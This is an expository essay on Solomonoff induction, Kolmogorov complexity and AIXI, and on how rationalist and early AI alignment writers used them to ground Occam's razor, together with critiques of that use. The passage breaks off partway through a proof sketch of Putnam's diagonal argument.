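# Solomonoff induction as a model of ideal reasoning in rationalist and early AI alignment writing

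## What Solomonoff induction is and who took it up

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, credits the rigorous version of 1970 and 1971 to Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov. No computer can carry out the rule exactly. People care about it as a candidate definition of ideal reasoning from evidence because, with unlimited computing power, it would predict nearly as well as any computable method on any data.

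From the early 2000s, a circle of writers who worried about future artificial intelligence treated Solomonoff induction as roughly a model of ideal reasoning. They used it to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and judged everyday reasoning against it. From about 2012, many of them came to think the ideal was misleading, mainly because it places the reasoner outside the world it reasons about.

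### Programs, machines and priors

Here, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as instructions. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal machine is one that can imitate any other such machine step by step, given a coded description of it. An ordinary computer would be universal if its memory never ran out. The length of the program needed for a given task depends on the choice of universal machine, much as it depends on the choice of programming language in practice.

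Program length also measures how complicated a thing is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on the chosen universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is all 9s, and a single line of code prints it. The other is random, and any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole number. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently between 1964 and 1966. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff came to it through an interest in induction, Kolmogorov through information and Chaitin through randomness.

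A prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before looking at the data. Bayes' rule updates the prior by multiplying it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all hypotheses sum to 1. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) gives the example of a coin that has two heads, two tails or one of each. If each possibility has a prior of 1/3 and four tosses all land heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 16/17 and the probability that it is fair falls to 1/17. The next toss then has a 33/34 probability of landing heads.

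Instead of giving each possibility a third, Legg points out, one could equally sort them into "fair" and "biased" and give each group a half. If the biased half is split evenly between two heads and two tails, the same four tosses give the two-headed coin a probability of 8/9. Such differences between priors become negligible with plenty of data, but with little data they can decide the answer, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to choose a prior. Solomonoff's proposal assigns a prior to every hypothesis that a computer can express.

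### The rule

Solomonoff induction uses a fixed universal machine and gives each program for it a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length counted in bits. A 10-bit program starts at 1/1024 and an 11-bit program at half that. Any program whose output contradicts the data is discarded, and the rest keep their weights. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 0.

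In symbols, as *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets them out, the starting weight of a data string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). The function M is the universal prior: it gives a weight to every possible data sequence before any observation. Rathmanner and Hutter offer a more homely reading of it. Feed the universal machine a program made of fair coin tosses, and M(x) is the chance that its output begins with x. Any particular 10-bit program turns up in ten tosses with probability 1/1024, and each further bit halves the chance.

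The weights can work as probabilities only if the set of programs is restricted. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^(−n), so the strings of any one length have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite. The solution is to allow only prefix-free programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. Bédard gives the example 0, 10, 110, 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and add up to exactly 1. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of any prefix-free set add up to at most 1. To prove this, we can match each string with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that string. The interval has width 2^(−length). Two intervals overlap only if one string begins the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set do not overlap, and their total width cannot exceed 1. The total can be less than 1. The probabilities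 of the next bit may also add up to a little less than 1, because some programs print a few bits and then never print another. One can rescale these probabilities or accept the shortfall.

Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print x. Turing proved that no general procedure can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is merely slow (the halting problem). M(x) can still be approximated by running more and more programs for more and more steps and adding the weight of each one that prints x. This total rises towards M(x), but no one knows at any stage how far it has left to rise, because a short program with a large weight may still print x after a very long time. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals. Sterkenburg notes that a later approximation to a prediction need not be closer to the true value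 than an earlier one.

### A worked example

Suppose that on some machine a 10-bit program prints 01 over and over. Suppose also that for any twenty bits, there is a 25-bit program that stores and prints them, then prints 1s forever. Five of its bits are instructions and the other twenty are the stored bits. These lengths are assumed for the sake of the arithmetic. The observed data are 01 repeated ten times.

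The repeating program fits the data, and so does the one literal program that stores exactly these twenty bits. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−25), so the prior odds are 2^15, or 32,768, to 1 in favour of repetition. Since both programs fit perfectly, the data leave those odds unchanged. The programs differ on the twenty-first bit, where the repeating program prints 0 and the literal program prints 1. If these were the only two programs, the probability of a 0 would be 32,768/32,769, or about 0.99997. If the bit turned out to be 1, the repeating program would be ruled out despite having fit the first twenty bits, leaving only the literal program.

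The data contributed a good deal to this result, alongside the preference for short programs. There are 2^20 literal programs, one for each string of twenty bits, and as a group they start with weight 2^(−5), which is 32 times the weight of the repeating program. Each observed bit eliminates half of the literal programs that remain. After five bits the group and the repeating program have equal weight, and after twenty only one literal program is left. An observation that doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another is called a bit of evidence. Twenty such bits move the odds from 32 to 1 against the repeating program to 32,768 to 1 in its favour.

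Minimum message length, a practical relative of the rule, picks the single hypothesis that gives the shortest total message, made up of the hypothesis followed by the data encoded with its help. Solomonoff induction instead keeps every program that fits the data in its average, including the literal program, which has a small weight.

### The guarantee

Predictions are usually scored by log loss. The loss on each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and 1/4 gives a loss of two bits. The losses for a whole sequence x add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to x.

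The central result about the universal prior is an inequality:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Here μ is any computable predictor, μ(x) is the probability it gives to the data x, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine imitate it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young 2026) gives the proof in three lines, but it is easiest to see with the coin tosses. The tosses begin with the program for μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)). The machine then behaves as μ does and prints x with probability μ(x). Any other programs that print x can only add to the total probability. Taking logarithms of both sides of the inequality shows that the total extra loss of Solomonoff induction against μ is at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence runs.

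Textbooks often define the universal prior instead as a weighted sum of every probability distribution μ that a program can describe, with weights 2^(−K(μ)). Kraft's inequality again keeps the total weight at or below 1, as in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Legg states a theorem that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor, which the field mostly ignores. The proof is even shorter in this second version, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Sterkenburg shows that the same step works for any weighted mixture of predictors, so the mixture's loss exceeds a member's loss by at most minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight.

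The 10-bit repeating program predicts the endless sequence 010101… from the example without loss, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 10 bits on it in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most ten times. On fair coin tosses, the best predictor loses one bit per toss, and Solomonoff induction does about equally badly because there is nothing to learn. The bound limits only how much more Solomonoff induction loses than another predictor. Since the bound does not grow with the data, the average excess loss per symbol shrinks towards zero, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) spells out.

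*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses that although the rule is Bayesian in form, the inequality holds for every data string, with no assumption about its source. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem does assume that some computable distribution μ generates the data, and under that assumption the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. In Legg's statement of the theorem, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over the infinite sequence, are at most (ln 2)/2 times K(μ), or about 0.35 for each bit of program length. Because this sum is finite, the errors must approach zero.

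The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the size of K(μ). If the best predictor needs a million-bit program, the guarantee allows a million bits of extra loss, and on a short stretch of data the bound may be too loose to be useful. Rathmanner and Hutter qualify this with the example of one complicated picture, about a million bits, shown repeatedly. The bound for the whole sequence is in the order of a million. But after the first copy, a short program can produce the rest by copying, and a refined bound on future errors, which counts only the information missing from the past data, drops to almost nothing. So most of the extra loss comes early, at least where the future resembles the past. The guarantee is also specific to the uncomputable rule itself, and no computable predictor can match it.

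### AIXI and AIXItl

In Solomonoff induction, predictions have no effect on what happens next. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction, with its own actions as part of the record, to predict what would follow each possible course of action, and it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". It is also uncomputable, so he defined a computable version, AIXItl, limited to programs of length l and running time t per cycle. AIXItl keeps the programs that provably never overstate their expected reward, runs them all, and follows the one with the highest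 estimate. Each cycle takes time of the order of t·2^l, and 2^l is about 10^30 when l is only 100 bits. In Hutter's formal set-up the agent and the environment are two separate machines with private working memories, and only actions, observations and rewards pass between them. Critics later called this separation the Cartesian boundary.

### The people who took it up

Hutter did this work at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis there under Hutter's supervision and in 2010 co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg wrote in the preface to his thesis that AIXI was not widely known among academics, though it had caught the imagination of people interested in "artificial general intelligence", machines that can handle any kind of problem. He added that even they were somewhat confused about it, so he wrote a less technical introduction.

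Many of those people met on mailing lists such as the AGI list, run by the researcher Ben Goertzel, and SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), which Eliezer Yudkowsky started to discuss the most drastic prospects of future technology. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. This small non-profit later devoted itself to making smarter-than-human AI safe, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog on human error that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a community site on the same subject, and its regulars became known as rationalists.

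Luke Muehlhauser led MIRI from 2011 to 2015, and Nate Soares, a researcher there, succeeded him. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, raised puzzles on the mailing lists and LessWrong about the universal prior. Rob Bensinger, who wrote for MIRI, explained to LessWrong readers the problem of naturalized induction, which is how to define good inductive reasoning for a reasoner that is itself a physical part of the world.

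Rationalist writers drew quite directly on the academic work. Muehlhauser wrote the first half of *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, a long LessWrong tutorial without equations. It quotes Legg and reuses examples from his thesis, including a parent who finds a chair by the refrigerator and fewer cookies in the jar, and the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, which might continue with 9 or, under a more contrived formula, with 33. The tutorial makes a larger claim than the thesis, which speaks of "optimal inductive inference", by presenting Solomonoff induction as the closest thing yet found to "a recipe for finding truth". It immediately says that following the recipe for even a simple question would take until after the heat death of the universe, but adds that a cook who cannot count out water molecules one by one can still measure half a cup and get a pretty good cake. This assumes that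 a rough version of the method gives roughly the right beliefs.

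## Occam's razor as program length

Yudkowsky had already used program length as a rough everyday measure in 2007, before the tutorial appeared. His essay *Occam's Razor*, published on Overcoming Bias, used it to explain why Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, are a simpler account of lightning than an angry god. More than a hundred later LessWrong posts and comments link to the essay. Its argument runs as follows:

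1. The length of a sentence is a poor measure of how complicated a claim is, because familiar words hide complexity.
2. The length of the shortest program is a proper measure, and switching to another programming language changes it only by a constant.
3. Each extra bit of program must at least halve the prior. Otherwise one would sooner or later decide that every fair coin is rigged.
4. So Maxwell's equations beat Thor, and "a witch did it" only makes the explanation longer.

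The essay is right that sentence length is a misleading measure of complexity and that "a witch did it" explains nothing. Its argument that program length is a neutral measure is much weaker, and the comparison with Thor depends on what else one already has to explain.

### Words that hide complexity

A common wording of the razor is "the simplest explanation that fits the facts". The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein replied that the simplest explanation is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Yudkowsky answers that this sentence is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. A speaker could shorten the whole sentence to a made-up word, "Fnord", but would first have to explain what it stands for, so the explanation would be no simpler.

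The Norse explained lightning as the work of Thor, a powerful and angry agent. Anger seems simple because people feel it without seeing the brain circuits that produce it. Someone who tried to explain a comedy show to an alien with no sense of humour would discover how complex a familiar reaction is. Maxwell's equations take far longer to explain to a person than Thor does, because the person may first have to learn calculus, yet Yudkowsky thinks there should be some sense in which the equations are simpler than a mind.

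This is a good objection to counting words, but it also applies to programs. Sentence length is misleading because speaker and listener share ready-made concepts. Every programming language also has ready-made instructions, and whatever they cover takes little code to express.

### How much the choice of machine matters

Yudkowsky's reply is that anyone who dislikes the chosen machine can design another for "only a constant complexity penalty". He is relying on the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found. Take two universal machines, A and B. Because B is universal, some program makes it imitate A. Call that program an interpreter and suppose it is c bits long. Any program for A will run on B if one puts the interpreter in front of it, so

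K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c, for every object x.

An interpreter in the other direction gives the same inequality with A and B exchanged, though the constant may differ. Neither constant depends on x. If an object's shortest program is billions of bits long, a difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters.

When there is little evidence, the choice of machine can matter more than the evidence does. A thousand-byte interpreter would be compact by ordinary standards, but its length is 8,000 bits, which corresponds to a factor of 2^8000 in prior weight. Suppose a doctor has thirty test results, and each one doubles the odds of one diagnosis against another. Together they shift the odds by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. If two machines disagree about the diagnoses by anywhere near 8,000 bits, the test results make no practical difference.

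One universal machine can reverse another's predictions even if no program has to be more than one bit longer on it. In the example from the previous section, a 10-bit program on machine A prints 01 forever, and a 25-bit program prints 01 ten times and then 1s forever. Machine B prints the second sequence whenever its input begins with 0. If the input begins with 1, B runs the rest of it exactly as A would. B is therefore universal, since it can run any program for A with one extra bit. But the program that switches to 1s is only one bit long on B, while the repeating program is 11 bits long. After ten repetitions of 01, the odds on B are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 1, whereas on A they were 32,768 to 1 that it is a 0.

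If the next bit is a 0, it rules out the built-in program, and B predicts as A does from then on. B's total loss is about 10 bits, well within the guarantee. But the guarantee is little help to someone who has only twenty bits and needs to predict the twenty-first, and one could also build a machine whose switch comes at the hundredth bit or the millionth.

Sterkenburg writes that the phrase "up to a constant" is "not innocuous". For two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as the data get longer, but if one fixes the data first and then chooses the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. So the theorem doesn't help someone who already has the evidence and has yet to pick a machine. Even in the long run, for every pair of universal priors of this kind, there are some infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge.

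Solomonoff tried for a long time to remedy this by finding one machine that is more natural than the rest, according to *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016). He later gave up and treated the choice as a subjective part of one's prior information. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weigh machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a machine to have short interpreters to and from some reference machine doesn't settle the choice either, because someone has to choose the reference machine.

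*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of universal machine does limited harm to prediction, adding at most a constant number of errors on any computable sequence. But if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee that any of the first m predictions will be right.

Leike and Hutter found no such limit for AIXI, the agent that acts on such predictions. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, they describe a world that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They call this outcome hell, and they construct a universal prior that gives the hell world most of the weight. The ordinary mixture of worlds keeps a small share, say 1 per cent. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, departing from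 the prescribed behaviour has an expected value of at most about 0.01. AIXI sticks to the prescribed behaviour if its expected value is higher than that. The hell world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations until the agent departs, so the agent never collects the evidence that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With such a prior, AIXI can settle for getting every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The machine that produces this prior need not look exotic, since at these settings it can run any program for the ordinary machine with only seven extra bits. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. Yudkowsky's essay is about belief, where the data usually arrive whatever one expects, so his argument mainly faces the short-run problem.

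One commenter on the essay defended the Norse, arguing that they would have done badly if they had measured simplicity on a Turing machine instead of in their own language, which carried useful assumptions about the world they lived in. Solomonoff induction does not specify which universal language to use, and the commenter thought English a fine choice. However, a language shaped by dealings with other people may suit questions about neighbours better than questions about the weather, and one learns that from experience rather than from a theorem about program length.

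Defenders of the universal prior also reply to the objection about the choice of machine that, if some computable process generates the data, priors based on different machines almost surely come to agree. They answer the complaint that no computer can carry out the rule by saying that a computer can approximate it. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot rely on both replies at once, because computable approximations need not come to agree.

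An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than chance. The sequence is built one bit at a time, by always adding whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. Laplace's rule, for instance, sets the probability of a 1 at the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. If ties are broken by adding a 0, the procedure produces 010101…, a very simple pattern. Every computable approximation to Solomonoff induction fails on some sequence in this way, and different approximations can fail on different sequences. Two approximations may therefore disagree forever on data that one can learn and the other cannot.

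This is a problem for the tutorial's comparison with baking, which depends on a rough version of the recipe giving roughly the same cake. Sterkenburg adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore means little until someone says which machine to use and why.

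### The shortest program or all of them

Yudkowsky's essay defines complexity by the shortest program, but when it describes how Solomonoff induction predicts, it adds up the weights of all programs. Soares argued in 2022, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, that the sum is the better measure of complexity too. His alternative is

−log₂ Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p that compute the same function.

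If a function has a single 17-bit program, both measures give 17 bits. If it has two 17-bit programs, Kolmogorov complexity is still 17 bits, but the alternative gives 16. The formula is a case of cross-entropy, a standard quantity in information theory. Here it measures how surprised, in bits, someone who predicts by Solomonoff induction would be to learn that this function is the true one.

The two measures can lead to different predictions. Suppose the only programs that fit the data are one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. Someone who looks only at the shortest program would expect a 0. In Solomonoff induction the 0 has a weight of 2/32 and the 1 has a weight of 3/32, so the probability of a 1 is 60 per cent.

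Soares proposed his measure because some parts of a program are arbitrary without being complicated. A program that draws a room has to put the zero point somewhere, perhaps in the centre or a corner. Specifying the point takes extra bits, but every choice gives a similar program that draws the same room, and the sum counts all of these programs. He thinks physics is full of such choices, since its laws hold wherever one puts the origin and whatever one treats as at rest. He takes this as evidence that the universe is simpler by his measure than by Kolmogorov's.

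Commenters pointed out that for finite strings the two measures differ by at most a constant that depends only on the language. Soares accepted this and withdrew much of his hope that the change would tidy up the theory. He kept the argument from physics, because even a constant of 10 bits lets the probabilities differ by a factor of 1,024. That argument is suggestive at best, since nobody has counted the programs and Soares describes his grasp of the relevant physics as tenuous. The change does give a cleaner way to teach the subject. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the probability that random code expresses a hypothesis, which simplifies the proofs. But the change doesn't remove the dependence on the machine, since both measures require choosing a language before counting bits.

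### Why each bit should halve the prior

Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives this sequence a probability of 1/64, as it does every sequence of six tosses. The hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to land exactly HTTHHT gives it a probability of 1, which is 64 times higher. But a program for the rigged coin has to store the six results, which takes six bits. If each bit halves the prior, these bits lower the rigged coin's prior by a factor of 64. This cancels its better fit, so the tosses don't favour it over the fair coin.

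This balance fails with a milder penalty. If each bit divided the prior by only 1.5, six stored bits would divide it by about 11, and the rigged coin would end up more than five times as probable as the fair one. Even if its program needed another ten bits for instructions, with the same penalty per bit, the rigged coin would overtake the fair coin by the fifteenth toss, whatever the results. A reasoner using this penalty would end up convinced that every coin is rigged to land exactly as it did.

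Under the halving rule, a longer program can still outweigh a shorter one if it fits the data better. Yudkowsky's example is the sequence HTHHTHHHTHHHHTHHHHHT, in which each run of heads is one longer than the last. The fair coin gives these twenty tosses a probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. If a program that predicts the growing runs with certainty is 15 bits longer than the fair-coin program, its prior weight is 2^15 times smaller, but it gives the sequence a probability 2^20 times larger, so its final weight is 32 times greater.

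The essay's coin argument is sound, but it supports less than it seems to. It compares 64 hypotheses that differ only in which six results they store. If they all get the same prior, none can have more than 1/64, because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. This does not determine how to divide the prior between hypotheses of different kinds, such as a short law of physics and a long story about a god.

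Something similar is true when there are infinitely many hypotheses. At most a thousand of them can have a prior above 1/1000, and at most a million can have one above 1/1,000,000. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so the priors of sufficiently long programs must all be tiny. But "sufficiently long" can mean any length, so this does not prove Occam's razor. One could give half of the total weight to a single program of a million bits, most of the rest to other programs of about that length, and very little to short ones, and the priors would still sum to 1.

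One reader of the essay asked how fast the prior should fall with length, and another answered that the only constraint is that the total converges, so it could fall as the exponential of an exponential, or more slowly. Hutter's short guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, also allows any prior that decreases as complexity grows, with 2^(−K) as one example. Halving the prior with each extra bit is mathematically convenient, mainly because of the link to coin tosses described in the previous section. That is a reason to adopt it as a convention, but it doesn't show that the world favours short programs.

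Choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing the machine. Sterkenburg builds on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which sharpens the rough agreement between the two definitions of the universal prior. One way to make a predictor is to list the hypotheses that a computer can at least approximate and give each a positive weight, by any rule that a computer can also approximate. This method yields exactly the same set of predictors as choosing a universal machine and weighting programs by length. So even weights that look perverse correspond to program lengths on some universal machine.

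### Whether the justification is circular

Solomonoff's convergence theorem shows that predictors that favour short programs converge to the true probabilities. This has been used to argue that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg finds this argument in the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, among other places, and thinks that it assumes what it sets out to show.

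Sterkenburg's objection uses the fact that predictors that favour short programs on some machine are equivalent to weighted mixtures of all the hypotheses that a computer can approximate, which he calls effective hypotheses. Using such a mixture assumes that one of these hypotheses is true, and Solomonoff's theorem makes the same assumption about the source of the data. The argument therefore amounts to the claim that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. Any Bayesian mixture over a countable set of hypotheses is likewise reliable if the source is in its set, whether or not its weights have anything to do with simplicity.

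A prior that favors short programs can speed up learning, because the bound on total error is smaller when the true hypothesis has a larger prior. But it helps only if the true hypothesis has a short program on the chosen machine, which depends on the world and does not follow from the theorem.

A LessWrong post, *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, recommended Sterkenburg's paper. Yudkowsky had already taken up the general worry about circularity in July 2008, in "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom". He granted that one cannot justify Occam's razor without relying on it, or on something like it. No argument would persuade every possible mind. A mind that expected complicated theories to be true, and took past failure as a sign of future success, would find its outlook confirmed each time it failed. He answered that people have to examine their principles with the minds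 they have. They can use the razor while asking how well it has worked and whether this looks like a universe in which it would work. He thought this different from ordinary circular reasoning, because the examination could reveal faults in the principle and lead one to change it.

That is a reasonable position, but it gives up the hope of deriving the razor from mathematics. Program length becomes a precise way to state a preference that people already had, and support for that preference has to come from experience. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook page also called *Occam's Razor* (2016), thinks experience flatly contradicts the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He prefers a defence by the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who treats the razor as a guide to inquiry. On Kelly's view, someone who always holds the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reaches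 the truth faster than someone who adds needless complications, even if the truth is complicated. Shalizi concedes that the proofs so far depend on awkward definitions of "complexity" and "faster".

More favourable evidence comes from machine learning. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studied networks that learn functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. When the researchers set a network's parameters at random, functions with short descriptions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its description length, which they measured with a standard compression method as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. This built-in bias towards simplicity could help explain why such networks do well on real data, which also tend to have structure. The paper discusses Sterkenburg's objections and concludes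 that the philosophical debate is still open.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly significant, but not that it supports a universal preference for simplicity. He thinks it identifies one particular bias, tied to one kind of compression, and that the useful work is to find out which data suit that bias. This seems the better reading, because the networks show that a certain preference for short descriptions works on certain data. That is the sort of evidence Yudkowsky's 2008 answer requires, but it falls well short of justifying a general preference for simplicity.

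### The witch and the thunder god

Yudkowsky's argument about the witch doesn't depend on any of these disputed claims. Someone describing the sequence 0101010101 in a message to a friend could blame it on a witch, but would still have to spell out the whole sequence, because the witch would fit any other sequence just as well. Yudkowsky calls the accusation "a useless prologue". This holds in any language, because mentioning the witch only adds to the message that would be needed without her.

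A commenter objected that a witch might be more likely to produce a neat sequence such as 01010101 than a messy one such as 00011011. Yudkowsky replied that the message would then contain the accusation, a program for neat sequences and the remaining data, and that one could leave out the accusation. He accepted the commenter's restatement that a neat sequence may favour witchcraft over a fair coin, but never over the simpler hypothesis that something odd other than witchcraft is going on.

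The commenter also pointed out that "witch" could mean something specific, such as a being with a humanlike mind who gets what she wants by unknown means. A program for such a being would make definite predictions, and could shorten the description of some data while lengthening that of others. The commenter expected it to be too long in all realistic cases, but rejecting it for that reason requires comparing program lengths, because the witch is no longer just a useless prologue.

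The case against Thor depends on a judgement about program length. Yudkowsky writes that it is "enormously easier" to program Maxwell's equations than an intelligent, emotional mind. He is probably right, but nobody has written the shortest program for either. Writing a program for something only sets an upper limit on its complexity. To show that Thor needs a long program, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can do that.

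One reader thought that the argument depended on the word "emotional". If intelligence has a simple mathematical core, as the reader took Yudkowsky to believe, then an intelligent god might have quite a short program, perhaps shorter than the one for known physics, with its many kinds of particle. Hutter's definition of AIXI takes only a few lines, which lends the suggestion some support. Others replied that the program would have to specify, as well as intelligence, a god who wants lightning, magnets and everything else to behave exactly as Maxwell's equations require, and that this would make it longer.

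Another commenter noted that the Norse already knew about human beings, so any model of their world had to include angry agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for a mind takes a billion bits and a program for Maxwell's equations takes 10,000. On their own, the equations are shorter by almost a billion bits. But if the world model already contains code for human minds, adding another mind may only require an instruction to rerun that code with a few changes. If the instruction and changes take 1,000 bits, Thor adds 9,000 fewer bits than the equations, which then need 9,000 bits of evidence in their favor to become equally probable.

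For an educated person today, Thor is the more complex explanation of lightning. Maxwell's equations also account for light, radio and electric motors, so a modern world model already has to include them, and adding Thor would make it longer. The Norse had none of that evidence. The commenter who defended their language thought that the thunder god was a bad theory because it fails under investigation, and that Occam's razor had little to do with it. Similarly, giant animals moving underground would have been a fair guess about earthquakes for people who had seen animals cause many other things.

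## The claim that it is the gold standard for reasoning

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that although no computer can carry out his method, it could serve as "a kind of 'Gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Rathmanner and Hutter adopt the phrase and compare the method with other ideals that people can only approximate. For example, twenty moves are enough to solve a Rubik's cube from any position. No one can plan such a solution during a contest, but a competitor who takes sixty moves knows that at least forty were unnecessary.

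Nobody can calculate how well Solomonoff induction would have done on a given set of data, so nobody can measure how far a computable method falls short of it. Solomonoff accepted this, but he thought one could often tell how much closer one method comes than another. Suppose two forecasters have total log losses of 120 and 100 bits on the same data. If Solomonoff induction's unknown loss is m bits, they fall short of it by 120 − m and 100 − m bits, so the second is 20 bits closer whatever m is.

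But m cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two scores. The ideal affects the comparison only if one also counts the length of each forecaster's program. Suppose the forecaster with the loss of 100 needed a 1,000-bit program, most of it copied from the data, and the other needed only 50 bits. The totals are then 1,100 and 170, and the forecaster with the worse score looks likely to predict better in future. As before, these lengths depend on the choice of machine.

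The LessWrong tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, which Alex Altair completed, applies the standard to science as a whole. Altair starts with a schoolbook version of the scientific method (observe, form a hypothesis, test it, then revise it or provisionally accept it) and complains that these steps are too vague to be an algorithm. In his exact version, an observation is a string of bits, a hypothesis is any program that outputs the string, and the only experiment is to wait for more bits. The ideal scientist keeps all the programs that still match and weights them by length, rather than accepting one hypothesis. Altair concludes that this leaves no room for a scientist's biases. However, the rule omits much of what scientists do, such as deciding what to measure and how to set up an experiment.

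*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives the fullest defence, in a conversation between an enthusiast called Blaine and a sceptical computer scientist called Ashley. Yudkowsky wrote it in December 2015 for Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations, and Bensinger posted it on LessWrong in March 2021.

Blaine begins with chess. In the 1830s the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside it. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He argued that gears can work through an algebra problem because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position leaves many moves open. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly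 by following every line of play to the end of the game. It took another 47 years and many new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Blaine grants that the gap was large, but thinks Shannon understood the problem in a way Poe did not. If people can't say how they would solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they are confused about what the problem is. On Blaine's account, Solomonoff showed how to reason from evidence given unlimited computing power, as Shannon had shown how to play chess.

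### The argument from the guarantee

The main argument that Solomonoff induction is the gold standard starts from the guarantee that its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program in bits. Blaine applies this to people. He supposes that a baby's brain starts out with 75 megabytes of wiring instructions, or 600 million bits. Solomonoff induction starts with no such knowledge. Each time it gives the next pixel in the baby's field of view half the probability that the baby would, it loses one bit more than the baby does, but its net extra loss can never exceed 600 million bits. The same argument applies to the mathematician Terence Tao if a computer could simulate him, because one of the programs in the mixture would then do so.

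Defenders of the standard infer from this that good reasoning works to the extent that it resembles the rule. One can then judge a way of reasoning by how far it departs from the rule.

No predictor that a computer can run has such a guarantee. The proof extends the construction from Putnam described in the previous section, which Sterkenburg (2018) calls Putnam's diagonal argument:

1. Take any computable predictor, A, and build Putnam's sequence against it, in which each bit is the one that A considers less likely.
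2. A gives each bit of this sequence a probability of 1/2 or less, so it loses at least one bit every time. After n bits, it has lost at least n.
3. The procedure that builds this sequence is itself a program, made up of A and a few extra instructions. Another predictor, C, can run that program and predict every bit with certainty, so C loses nothing.
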